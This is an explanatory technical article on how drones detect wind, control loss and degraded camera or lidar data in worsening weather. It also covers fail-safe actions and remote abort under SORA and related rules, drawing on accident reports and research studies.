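# Self-diagnosis, fail-safe behaviour and remote abort for drones in worsening weather

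## What do self-diagnosis, fail-safe and remote abort mean for a drone?

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Many drones now fly their routes without continuous manual control. A remote pilot supervises one or more of them and can step in. Wind, rain, fog and poor light can each make a flight unsafe after it has begun. Self-diagnosis is the drone's ability to detect, in flight, that its control or perception is getting worse. A fail-safe action is a planned response to this decline, such as returning, diverting or landing. A remote abort is a command from the ground that ends the mission early.

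A delivery drone is halfway through a seven-mile trip when the wind rises and it starts to rain. For the flight to end well, five things have to happen. Equipment on the drone or on the ground has to sense the change. Software or a person has to judge whether the change matters, because a ten-second gust may need no response, while a front that will stay over the route for an hour may require landing immediately. The same software or person then has to choose an action, and the drone has to carry it out with motors, battery and sensors that the weather is already straining. Finally, the drone has to reach a safe state, which usually means being on the ground with its motors stopped, somewhere it cannot hurt anyone.

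Regulators use a similar sequence for avoiding collisions. *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2020), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's drone glossary, gives it as see, decide, act and feedback. Feedback also matters in bad weather, because a person or a system has to notice when a drone that has turned for home is making no headway and needs a new plan.

The five steps together are less reliable than any one of them. If each step works 99 times in 100, and the steps fail independently, all five work only about 95 times in 100. The steps are unlikely to fail independently, though, because rain on a camera lens can spoil both the sensing at the start and the landing at the end.

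### The terms on one flight

Suppose software on the example drone detects that the drone is drifting off its track although its motors are running near full power. This is self-diagnosis, which covers both sensing and judging the drone's condition. Engineers call the function that does the checking a monitor. Here the monitor has found degradation, a loss of performance short of complete failure.

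If the drone then turns towards a landing site closer than its base, it is performing a fail-safe action. The operator, the organisation responsible for the flights, prepares such actions before take-off.

If the monitor raises no alarm but the remote pilot sees a squall on the weather radar and orders the drone down, that is a remote abort. The drone may fly the same diversion as before, but a person on the ground started it, and the order had to reach the drone by radio or over a network.

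Flight termination ends the flight at once, usually by stopping the motors, even if this means losing the drone. The example drone then falls, or drifts down under a parachute if it has one, with little control over exactly where it lands. After a remote abort, by contrast, it flies under control to a chosen place.

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), an international method that sets safety requirements by the risk of a drone operation, sets out the order in which these responses should come. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the EU text in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). While the example drone copes with the wind inside its planned corridor, the operation is normal. If the operation cannot continue under standard procedures but nobody is in immediate danger, the situation is abnormal. The crew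 should then apply contingency procedures, which either return the flight to normal or end it safely. Most fail-safe actions and remote aborts belong at this stage. If no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or the outcome "highly relies on providence", the crew has lost control of the operation and moves to emergency procedures, including flight termination.

EASA also links these states to the drone's location. A contingency volume surrounds the planned corridor, and a drone that the wind pushes into it is by definition in an abnormal situation, even if it is flying steadily. Emergency procedures should start at the outer edge of that volume. The operator sets aside a buffer on the ground beneath and beyond that edge, within which a drone that is out of control should come down. An unplanned flight termination counts as loss of control even when the drone falls inside the planned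 area, so the operation has failed under SORA even if the remote pilot was right to terminate the flight.

### What keeps the drone on its route

The autopilot is the onboard computer and software that keep the drone in the air and on course. Many times a second, it compares the drone's position and motion with the plan and adjusts the motors to correct any difference. A drone held up by several rotors resists a side wind by leaning into it. Leaning takes thrust, so a stronger wind leaves less thrust in reserve.

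The autopilot works from an estimate of position and speed, because no single sensor gives both quickly and accurately. Accelerometers and gyroscopes respond almost instantly, but the errors in a position worked out from them grow with time. Satellite navigation does not accumulate error in that way, but it updates more slowly and can jump or drop out. The software therefore predicts the drone's movement from the fast sensors and corrects the prediction with the slower ones. For a single distance along the route, the correction looks like this:

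new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the trust placed in the measurement. If the prediction puts the drone at 100 metres, the satellite receiver gives 104 metres and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 metres. A monitor can also track the gap between prediction and measurement, here four metres, because if such gaps stay large, either a sensor or the prediction has probably gone wrong.

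The command link is the radio or network connection that carries commands to the drone and its status back. The CAA defines latency as the link's round-trip delay between the ground and the drone. The link is lost when the remote pilot can no longer manage the flight through it. Remote abort is then impossible, and the drone has only its own monitors and the fail-safe actions that the operator loaded beforehand. EASA's pre-flight checks include loading automatic lost-link procedures.

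A drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) when its remote pilot does not keep it in view with their own eyes. Under Part 107, the main US rules for commercial drones, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the operator has a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. At three and a half miles, the pilot of the example drone cannot see it rock in the gusts or tell how hard it is raining there. Everything the pilot learns about the flight comes from instruments, forecasts and the command link. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still expects operators to stay aware of changing weather. Its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) also says that many of the drones it expects to fly this way are highly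 automated and need no constant input from a pilot.

The CAA uses "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Companies and reporters use "autonomous" more loosely, often for drones that a pilot watches throughout. The CAA defines a remote pilot as someone who either works the controls or monitors an automatic flight while able to change its course at any time. By that definition, the power to abort is part of what makes someone a remote pilot.

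### Three kinds of trouble

A drone in difficulty may have a broken part. It may also be intact but outside its operating limits, the range of wind, rain, temperature, visibility and light it is meant to fly in. Or it may be intact and able to reach its landing site, but have sensors that give the autopilot misleading data.

The loss of a propeller brought down an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Huntington Woods, Michigan, outside Detroit, on November 20, 2026. The drone had just left a package in a back garden and was climbing away when it hit a fibre-optic cable, which knocked off the propeller. CNN described video of it wobbling out of control before it crashed onto the garage next door. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, it also became entangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. The missing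 propeller explains the last seconds of the flight, but even here the first failure was that the drone did not avoid the cable.

In the wind example, the drone can go backwards even with every motor delivering its full rated thrust, and a self-test that looks for faulty components will pass. The CAA's glossary distinguishes a "failure", which stops an item from working as intended, from a "malfunction", which is any condition in which the operation is outside specified limits. The CAA's *OSO 8*, guidance on one of the operational safety objectives (OSOs), the numbered requirements in SORA, makes the same distinction. It tells operators to write procedures for critical environmental conditions as well as for technical problems with the drone, problems with the outside systems it depends on, and human error.

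A sensor that gives misleading data is harder to catch than one that stops working. A camera with water on its lens still delivers images, and a satellite navigation receiver can keep reporting positions that drift away from the drone's true location. EASA asks operators to plan for both drift and complete loss of satellite navigation, and to describe how they would detect each. During drift, the autopilot can hold the drone steady over the wrong place. A monitor can find the error only by comparing sources, for instance the satellite position and the camera's view of the ground.

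The distinction affects both the design and the response. A spare motor or receiver helps when the first one breaks, but rain that blinds one camera may also blind a second of the same type. Returning to base can take a drone out of strong wind if it has enough power to get there, but a drone with a wrong position estimate may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. Worsening weather can cause all three problems on one flight.

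### What "safe" means in the air

A car with a fault can often pull over. A drone has no equivalent, because staying in one place in the air uses power, and more of it in a strong wind. A drone that depends on wings for lift cannot hover and has to keep moving. The battery therefore limits how long a drone can wait in the air for the weather to pass.

Ending the flight means choosing whom or what to protect. If the example drone is over a suburb, landing in the nearest garden gets it down soonest, but with its propellers turning, among people who do not expect it. Flying home avoids the garden but keeps a struggling aircraft above rooftops for another three and a half miles. Landing in a pond might protect everybody but would destroy the drone.

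SORA prioritises people on the ground and crewed aircraft over the drone. Its target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. For collisions with crewed aircraft, in airspace where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours. Neither target counts damage to the drone, and EASA accepts a controlled crash or splashdown as a way to end an emergency. The CAA's general definition of safety is broader, covering the risk of harm to persons or property. An operator may well care about the drone and its parcel too, and the cost of losing them gives it a reason to prefer flying home.

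Stopping the motors can endanger people below. According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds (about 36 kilograms) empty, and the low-altitude band for such flights reaches up to 400 feet. Without air resistance, an object falling from that height would hit the ground after five seconds at about 49 metres per second, or 110 miles per hour. Air resistance would slow the drone, but the impact could still kill someone. Logan Coomes, whose garage the Michigan drone hit, told the station that on a summer night there might have been children in the garden. The same fall over an empty field might harm no one, so the safety of flight termination depends heavily on where the drone is when someone orders it.

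### The scale of present operations

In November 2026 Amazon reported nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. Its drones fly up to about seven and a half miles from base. In August it had 11 US sites, each serving roughly 175 square miles, and planned a sixfold expansion to nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, according to Greenawalt (2026), writing for the company in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*. Zipline (2026), another delivery company, reported more than 2.5 million deliveries since it began, including one million in the preceding year, an average of about 2,700 a day. Wing, Google's sister company, had passed one million in total by August, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal as it expands* (2026). Britain is moving more cautiously. Popa (2026) reported in *Amazon's drone fleet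 is expanding sixfold in America and capped at 100* that Amazon's only site there is capped at 100 deliveries a day and is the subject of an accident investigation.

With this many flights, even rare events become likely over time. The customer in Huntington Woods had seven minutes' notice of the drone's arrival, so a round trip probably takes about 15 minutes. At 6,000 flights a day, that adds up to 1,500 flight hours daily and a million in about 22 months. SORA does not govern American flights, but by its standard Amazon's present traffic would have to run for almost two years with fewer than one death on the ground. If flights grew sixfold along with the number of towns, they would reach a million hours in under four months.

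## How can a drone tell that the wind is too strong for it?

A multirotor, a drone held up by several rotors, holds its position by leaning into the wind, so that the thrust carrying its weight also pushes against the wind. The wind is too strong once the drone would have to lean further than the autopilot allows or the motors can sustain, and the drone then starts to drift.

### Tilt and top airspeed

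In a steady wind, the vertical part of the thrust balances the drone's weight and the horizontal part balances the drag of the air. Dividing the second by the first gives

tan(tilt) = drag / weight

Drag grows roughly with the square of airspeed, the speed of the air past the drone:

drag = ½ × air density × drag coefficient × frontal area × airspeed²

For a given drone, tan(tilt) rises with the square of airspeed, so top airspeed varies with the square root of tan(maximum tilt). Hovering in a 12 m/s wind requires the same tilt as flying at 12 m/s through still air. A drone's top speed in still air is therefore also the strongest steady wind in which it can hold its position.

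*DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), lists two pairs of tilt and speed limits from that drone's manual: 25° with 35.8 mph (16 m/s), and 30° with 40.3 mph. Starting from the first pair, the formula predicts 39.8 mph at 30°, close to the manual's figure. With a 15° limit it gives 16 × √(0.268 / 0.466), or about 12 m/s. The manual's wind limit was also 12 m/s, so an M210 held to 15° would need all of its permitted tilt just to hold its position in the strongest wind it was meant to fly in. A battery fault imposed roughly this tilt limit on the police drone that blew away over Poole in 2020.

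The square law is an approximation. The open-source autopilot software PX4 also models propeller drag that grows in direct proportion to airspeed. If all the drag grew this way, a 15° tilt limit would limit the M210 to only 9 m/s. *Decoupling pitch and angle of attack with a variable-incidence wing* reports tilts of 15° at 8 m/s, 20° at 10 m/s and 25° at 12 m/s in field flights. Scaling down from 25° at 12 m/s, the square-root rule predicts 9.1 m/s at 15° and direct proportion predicts 6.9 m/s, so the measured 8 m/s falls between them. That drone also had a wing, which changes both lift and drag, so the flights are not a clean test of either rule.

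Weight also matters, because a lighter drone of the same shape has to lean further in the same wind. If a parcel makes up a fifth of the take-off weight and adds no drag, delivering it lowers the drone's top airspeed at a fixed tilt limit by about 11% for the flight home.

The motors set a separate limit. To hold altitude, thrust has to equal weight divided by cos(tilt), which at 25° is only 10% more than in a windless hover. Motors that can lift twice the drone's weight manage this easily. A drone whose motors can lift only 10% more than its weight reaches full thrust at about 25° and has none left for climbing or correcting a wobble.

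### Gusts, buildings, ice and wings

A gust pushes a drone downwind before the drone has tilted to resist it. If the wind jumps from 8 to 12 m/s, drag more than doubles, and a drone with the M210's limits would accelerate downwind at about 1.4 m/s², moving about 18 centimetres in the first half-second. That drift matters next to a wall, though hardly at all at 100 metres.

A drone can hold its position better if it measures gusts directly. *Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs* (2026) describes a multirotor with an airspeed probe on a boom and a controller that repeatedly plans its next movements from a prediction. In isolated gusts, the root-mean-square position error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.144 metres with PX4's standard controller, 0.120 metres with the predictive controller alone, and 0.048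 metres when the predictive controller also used the wind reading. Outdoors, in a mean wind of 4 m/s with gusts to 7.5 m/s, the error along the boom fell by 54% but the error across it hardly changed, so one probe helps only against gusts from one direction.

Near buildings the wind also changes from place to place. It speeds up around corners and breaks into eddies behind walls, so a drone can cross from shelter into the full wind within a few metres, and a forecast for the area will not show where. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this, in which a bank of fans blows air past an obstacle and a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone with four rotors, flies back and forth through the wake along a one-metre line.

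Ice reduces the motors' reserve for resisting wind. It adds weight, and it spoils the shape of the propeller blades, so the motors have to spin faster to produce the same thrust. A drone can therefore fail in a wind that it handled an hour earlier.

A winged drone in cruise keeps its chosen airspeed in a headwind without leaning into it, so its ground speed falls by the speed of the wind. At an airspeed of 20 m/s, it advances at 6 m/s into a 14 m/s wind. In a 20 m/s wind it makes no progress, although its airspeed and attitude look normal. A sudden gust from behind can be more dangerous than one from ahead because it lowers the drone's airspeed, and the wing stops producing enough lift if airspeed falls too low.

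Many winged drones take off and land on rotors, and while they hover, their wings give the wind more surface to push on. DeltaQuad's *High Wind Failsafe Trigger* describes an automatic response, such as returning or landing, when one such drone detects wind above 14 m/s. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the check for a failed forward-thrust motor while these drones fly on their rotors may also report a working motor as failed if it cannot keep up with a strong headwind.

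### Estimating the wind without a wind sensor

Wind sensors are awkward to carry. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a High-Precision Wind-Estimation UAV with Onboard Sensors*, give the example of a commercial ultrasonic sensor for the DJI Matrice 300. It adds 780 grams, draws 12 watts and needs a mast about 37 centimetres above the rotors to escape their airflow. Many multirotors work out the wind from their own motion instead:

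wind velocity = velocity over the ground − velocity through the air

Satellite navigation supplies the velocity over the ground. The M210 estimates its velocity through the air from its tilt and motor speeds, according to the AAIB. If an M210 leans 15° into the wind, its airspeed is about 12 m/s by the formula above. The headwind is then 7 m/s if the drone is advancing at 5 m/s, or 15 m/s if it is sliding backwards at 3 m/s.

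Tilt alone is an unreliable measure of wind when the drone is speeding up or turning, because the drone also leans to do those things. In *Realtime Wind Estimation using Low Cost Quadrotor Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, Udagedara and Bisheban (2026) take the accelerometer reading, subtract the acceleration that the known thrust and rotation should produce, multiply the remainder by the drone's mass to get the drag, and solve the drag equation for airspeed. They tested this only in simulation, but the two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, offer a related method for real drones. PX4 users calibrate it by flying back and forth in still air. ArduPilot users weigh the drone and measure its front and side areas from photographs (*Windspeed Estimation and Baro Compensation*). ArduPilot can also use the result to correct its barometer readings, because air flowing over an exposed autopilot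 can make the drone climb or descend by a few metres.

Yu and colleagues got some of the best results. They hung a light barrel under a Matrice 300 to increase its drag, then recorded the force on the drone in a wind tunnel at speeds up to 8 m/s. They tested every heading because the same wind pushes harder on some sides than on others. The typical error was 0.06 m/s in a 10 m/s tunnel wind, 0.22 m/s in an outdoor hover and 0.38 m/s in fast indoor flight.

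The method is less accurate in light winds, because the force is small compared with the sensor noise, but this matters little for safety. In fast flight, the air entering the propellers changes their thrust, so the calculated drag is wrong. The force estimate is accurate only for changes slower than about half a cycle per second, so the method largely misses a one-second gust. The outdoor reference sensor, six metres from the drone, gave a reading only about every three seconds, which was too slow to check short gusts.

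Cheaper or less carefully calibrated systems estimate wind less accurately. *Online Wind Mapping for Coupled Path Planning and Contouring Control of Quadrotors* reports a typical error of 0.72 m/s in fan winds up to 5 m/s, although overestimates and underestimates cancelled out to leave an average bias of only 0.003 m/s. *Onboard Wind Estimation for Small UAVs Equipped with Low-Cost Sensors* (2026) reports an error of nearly 2 m/s in speed and about 10° in direction in a flight test, but the test had no direct measurement of the true wind, so the error figure is itself uncertain. Turbulence also limits how accurately any software can estimate the mean wind. In the simulations of *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), the turbulent fluctuations were about as large as the estimator's remaining error.

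An error of 2 m/s is serious for a drone with a 12 m/s limit, because the drone could report 10 m/s when the wind has already reached 12. Some errors also persist throughout a flight. A drag coefficient that is 20% wrong shifts the calculated airspeed by about 10%. With ice on the blades, the motors spin faster than the thrust model predicts, and the estimate can include wind that is not there.

A good wind estimate is of little use unless the software acts on it. PX4 can warn, hold, return, land or terminate the flight when the wind passes a chosen speed, but by default it takes no action.

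### Signs that control is failing

A wind limit is the same for every drone of one type, whether its propellers are new or chipped. A monitor can instead check how well each drone is flying in the wind.

The most obvious sign is tracking error, the gap between where the drone should be and where it is, but it often shows up late because the controller works to keep it small. *Control of Fully Actuated Aerial Vehicles* (2026) compared two controllers on a drone that can push sideways without leaning, using a fan to create gusts and a plate attached to the drone to catch more wind. Both controllers followed the waypoints about equally well, but one let the drone rock and oscillate more, a difference that a monitor checking only position would have missed.

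The drone's attitude gives an earlier sign. PX4 can detect when the tilt differs from the commanded tilt by more than a set angle for one second, or when the drone drops too far below its commanded height. By default, it does not act in flight when it detects either. The one-second wait filters out brief gusts, but a small drone can flip in less than a second.

A drone whose motors are near maximum thrust has almost no thrust in reserve, even if it is still exactly on course. The monitor needs to check each motor separately. A drone with four rotors steadies itself by speeding some up and slowing others down, so one motor at its limit can prevent a correction even if the average across all four is only 80%. Reaching the tilt limit is an equivalent warning. Neither sign reveals the cause, since a heavy load, ice, a weak battery and a strong wind all raise the demand on the motors.

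The remaining sign is disagreement between predicted and measured motion. Engineers call the gap a residual and divide it by its expected spread, or standard deviation:

z = (measurement − prediction) / standard deviation

A simple test raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. In the earlier position example, the satellite reading was four metres from the prediction and the standard deviation was 1.5 metres, so z is 2.7 and the reading passes. For several measurements at once, the test uses rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the list of gaps and S is the matrix of their expected variances and covariances.

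PX4 applies a test of this kind to every measurement it uses for navigation, with limits set in standard deviations. It discards readings that fail and may eventually reset its estimate to match the sensor. But strong vibration can corrupt the predicted height so badly that PX4 rejects correct barometer readings.

### False alarms against delay

A small but lasting fault may never produce one large residual. A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead:

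new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold h. Subtracting an allowance k, often 0.5, from each z keeps the total low while the residuals are only noise. In the example above, a z of 2.7 adds about 2.2 each time, so five such readings in a row would pass a threshold of 10. This version detects shifts in one direction, and a second total can detect shifts in the other.

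Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second, the noise follows a bell curve, each reading is independent of the last, and a fault shifts the average z from 0 to 1. Standard approximations give these results with k = 0.5:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3 | 74 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Running total above 5 | 94 seconds | 1 second |
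| Running total above 10 | 3.9 hours | 2 seconds |
| Running total above 15 | 24 days | 3 seconds |

Each extra second of delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. A single-reading test that raised one false alarm every 3.9 hours would take about four minutes to detect the same fault.

The acceptable threshold in the table depends on the number of flights. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would have about 380 false alarms daily with a threshold of 10, and two or three with a threshold of 15. If each one caused an unplanned landing, the monitor could create more danger than it removed. Real wind makes the trade-off worse, because a gust pushes many consecutive readings the same way and the total climbs much faster than assumed in the table.

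### Can a monitor warn before control is lost?

In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tried to detect slow degradation while a drone still flew normally. They simulated a drone running PX4 and introduced either a slowly growing error in its accelerometers and gyroscopes or small, irregular delays in its control software. A separate program used a simple model to predict the drone's next state, measured the gap between the predicted and reported states, and averaged recent gaps. The alarm threshold was the normal average (0.016) plus 2.5 times the standard deviation (0.006), which comes to 0.031.

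The alarm came on average 6.8 seconds before visible instability with the sensor error and 5.1 seconds before with the timing faults. In the sensor runs, the median position error was still below 0.12 metres when the alarm came. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs, but one that did so on one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing that test. According to the paper's introduction, the alarm came about 12 seconds into the sensor fault, and the rival detector's came at about 40 seconds, when a clear tracking error appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the 6.8-second average, which would put visible instability at about 19 seconds.

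Ganiuly and colleagues did not test in real flight or in wind. The lack of wind matters more here because a gust, like a fault, can make a drone deviate from a prediction that leaves wind out. Setting the threshold from windy flights would reduce false alarms caused by gusts but could delay the detection of a real fault.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, used real drones and no model of their motion. They measured how closely each change in rotor speed resembled the one just before it, on a scale from −1 to 1. A stable control loop recovers quickly from a small disturbance. Near instability it recovers slowly, and successive readings become more alike. If half of a disturbance remains after each step, for instance, it halves in one step, but if 90% remains, it takes between six and seven.

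Researchers flew a drone 247 times with one propeller either intact or missing 10% or 15% of a blade tip, sometimes in wind from a large fan. With 10% damage, the drone followed its course almost as well as when intact, yet the rotor signal had already risen. The increase was clear across many flights but weak in any single one. A randomly chosen reading from the 10% group exceeded one from the undamaged group 59% of the time, and one from the 15% group did so 76% of the time. The 247 flights exclude any that ended in a crash. The signal has to be compared with a record of normal behaviour, and it shows neither the cause of the trouble nor how close the drone is to losing control.

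*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, turned this signal into an alarm and tested it on recorded flights of four drones. The alarm sounded up to 0.9 seconds before loss of control. One of the drones made 17 indoor flights in wind from fans, and four of these ended in "flyaways", uncontrolled climbs that began with violent swings in rotor speed. The alarm caught all four and sounded falsely on one of the 13 normal flights. Its forecast of the moment of failure was off by about 0.7 seconds on average, nearly as long as the longest warning. Half a second is enough time for an onboard controller to respond, but too short for a remote pilot.

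### Can an adaptive controller hide the danger?

An adaptive controller changes its own settings or its model of the drone as conditions change, which can help greatly in wind. *Adaptive SINDy* (2026) reports flights of a Crazyflie in turbulent air from four fans. A standard controller with fixed settings crashed on every attempt, while the adaptive one completed all 15 flights. *Robust and Agile Quadrotor Flight via Adaptive Unwinding-Free Quaternion Sliding Mode Control* (2025) describes a test of a drone on a pivoting rig, with a strong wind switched on after 15 seconds. The version with fixed settings became unstable, while the adaptive version steadied the drone but with a noticeably larger lasting error than before the wind started.

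When such a controller works well, it can hide from a monitor how close the drone is to its limits. If the controller cancels the wind's push, the tracking error stays small. If the monitor also takes its predictions from the adapted model, the residuals shrink as the model comes to include the wind's effect. But adaptation adds no thrust and does not raise the tilt limit. For a drone that can reach 16 m/s, a 12 m/s wind produces 56% of the drag it can oppose, a 14 m/s wind 77% and a 15 m/s wind 88%. The drone might hold position equally well in all three winds and still be blown away by the next gust.

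An adaptive controller can hide a drone's shrinking control margin from a monitor that checks only tracking error or residuals from the adapted model. A monitor that compares tilt and motor output with their limits can still detect it. The controller's learned correction is also useful evidence, since a growing correction means that the drone is working harder to stay where it is. The residual test can use a fixed model of the drone in calm air, but its alarm then has to allow for ordinary wind.

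Checking the limits does not catch every danger. The drone that flew away in four of 17 fan-wind flights used a controller that reacts to measured accelerations, the same general type that held attitude steadier in the gust comparison above. According to van Beers and colleagues, vibration in those measurements combined with a sudden gust can make this kind of controller unstable, so the drone can lose control while it still has thrust to spare. The rotor-speed signal is meant to catch such cases, but it depends on a record of normal behaviour. An adaptive controller's normal behaviour changes with the wind. None of these experiments paired an adaptive controller with an independent monitor in natural wind.

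## How can a drone tell that rain, fog or changing light has spoiled its vision?

A drone that holds its position well in the wind may still be in the wrong place if weather or light has corrupted its navigation data. Many drones use cameras to track their own motion, avoid obstacles and find the landing site. Some also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. These sensors usually keep producing data in bad weather, so the software has to determine from the data whether they are reliable.

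### What weather and light do to cameras and lidar

Fog droplets scatter light from an object away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, so the object fades into the grey. *FogDrive (2026)*, a set of simulated driving scenes, uses the standard formula for this:

image brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = e^(−β × distance)

The number β grows as fog thickens. If visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, an object 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 50 metres in just over three seconds.

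A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so if fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, an obstacle at 50 metres returns only 5% of its clear-air echo. The droplets also produce echoes. According to *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, echoes from dense fog, dust or rain mist often form a false "wall" at the edge of the cloud, while rain and snow produce randomly scattered false points, mostly close to the sensor. A drone may brake for the wall or swerve around the points.

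Real objects in the air can have the same effect. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) reports 15 flights of a lidar drone through a forest at a target speed of 1 m/s. Clouds of leaves thrown up from the ground made the drone dodge sharply 19 times, and two of those dodges ended in failed flights. The lidar had measured the leaves correctly, but the software treated them as obstacles.

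Darkness does not trouble lidar, which supplies its own light, but a camera in poor light has to accept a noisier image or a longer exposure. Longer exposures blur. For a camera pointing straight down,

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × ground speed × exposure time / height

If a drone flies at 10 m/s, 20 metres above the ground, and its camera has a focal length of 800 pixels, the image of the ground blurs by 0.4 pixels in a one-millisecond exposure and by 8 pixels in a 20-millisecond one. A lamp allows shorter exposures, but dust or haze reflects its light back into the lens as glare.

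Bright light also destroys detail, because once a pixel reaches its maximum value, no later processing can recover what was there. A drone that flies out of a building's shadow may record several white frames before its automatic exposure adjusts.

An image can also be sharp and well lit but contain nothing to track. Visual odometry estimates a drone's motion by following small distinctive features from one image to the next. NASA concluded that its Ingenuity helicopter most likely crashed on Mars because the smooth sand ripples below it lacked surface texture. General Aviation News (2024) reported that about 20 seconds after take-off the software could no longer find enough features, and the resulting errors led to a touchdown at high horizontal speed. Fresh snow or calm water could cause the same problem on Earth.

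D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, tested a drone that drops markers or marks walls when visual features are scarce. This reduced the typical position error by about 35% in a corridor, with five runs per configuration. Across 900 simulated runs, the position estimate also diverged less often when the drone flew more slowly, which any drone can do if the wind allows it.

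### How much the sensors lose

In *Saranga*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles one metre in front of several sensors small enough for a drone. A depth camera failed in artificial fog and lost accuracy in artificial snow. The lidar lost accuracy in fog and missed glass, clear film and a matt black sheet. Radar missed only the film. Ultrasound detected everything, with an average accuracy of 89%. A palm-sized drone steering by ultrasound completed 18 of 20 runs through dense fog and all 20 in near-darkness. However, the ultrasound's range was only about 1.7 metres, which a delivery drone in cruise would cross in about a tenth of a second. The test drone's top speed was 2 m/s.

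The longest outdoor test used sensors meant for cars. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed cameras, lidar and radar at fixed targets up to 250 metres away for about two years, with weather instruments across the site. On one day with two spells of rain, the camera image lost sharpness as the heavy early rain intensified. The later rain stayed below 7 mm an hour, but the image was at times worse than in the downpour because drops had settled on the camera housing's window. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped.

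Lidar echoes from a target weakened in heavy rain and in fog, but the number of points on the target rose, probably because the wet surface scattered more light. A monitor that only counted points would have registered this degradation as an improvement.

A weather report is therefore a poor guide to what a drone's sensors can detect. Even with five instruments on one site, the uncertainty in the rainfall rate reached about 20 mm an hour during the downpour, and rain gauges don't measure the drops on a lens. Smith and colleagues concluded that relying on weather measurements alone would force operators to set very cautious limits, and that a vehicle may do better to assess its own sensors. Their sensors were stationary on the ground, whereas airflow around a drone might clear the lens or drive more rain onto it.

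### Why confidence can stay high when the answer is wrong

The obvious way for a drone to assess its vision is to read the confidence score that comes with each result. Most drone vision now relies on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. A network that looks for a landing pad typically computes a score and converts it into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the network's settings until high scores go with correct answers on the training images, but it doesn't determine the score for an image unlike any of them. The score is roughly a weighted sum of the features the network extracts, such as edges and corners. If glare off a wet roof doubles the strength of those features, the score can rise from 2 to 4, and the confidence from 88% to 98%, even though there is no landing pad in the picture.

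Some networks instead estimate the likely size of their own error. The usual training penalty for one coordinate is

penalty = ½ × (error / σ)² + log σ

where σ is the error that the network predicts. For an actual error of 4 pixels, the penalty is 8 if σ is 1, about 1.9 if σ is 4, and about 2.8 if σ is 16. Training therefore discourages both false confidence and excessive caution, but again only on the training images. On unfamiliar ones, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn, a network can be highly confident and badly wrong.

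Conventional position estimators have the same weakness. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) provoked failures in a camera-based estimator by moving it fast and flying it towards plain surfaces. The estimator reported a range that should have contained the true position about 99.7% of the time. On two of the three axes, the true position left that range when the estimate drifted. One cause is that the software also estimates slowly changing errors in the accelerometers and gyroscopes, so it can wrongly attribute the effect of a bad camera measurement to those sensors. The bad measurement can then pass the residual test described earlier.

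### Checking the quality of the image

The simplest independent monitor measures the image directly, without using the network. Average brightness shows whether the image is too dark or overexposed, and a jump in brightness between frames indicates a sudden change of light. To detect blur, software often uses the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Sharp edges produce large differences, so a low variance in the Laplacian values across the image suggests blur. These calculations take little computing power and need no training data.

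A sharp picture of a blank wall can have as few edges as a blurred picture. *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025) reports a test of image-quality measures for visual navigation. They detected changes in light and a lack of texture, but the blur measure was highest in static scenes instead of fast ones. A drone that relied on it could reject good images while hovering and accept blurred ones when flying fast.

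Comparing an image with something known helps a drone tell whether the image is bad or the scene is just dull. Smith and colleagues measured sharpness on a printed edge at a fixed distance, and a drone could do the same with the markings on its pad before take-off. In flight, a drop on the lens stays in one part of the image while the landscape moves past, so software can look for patches that never change.

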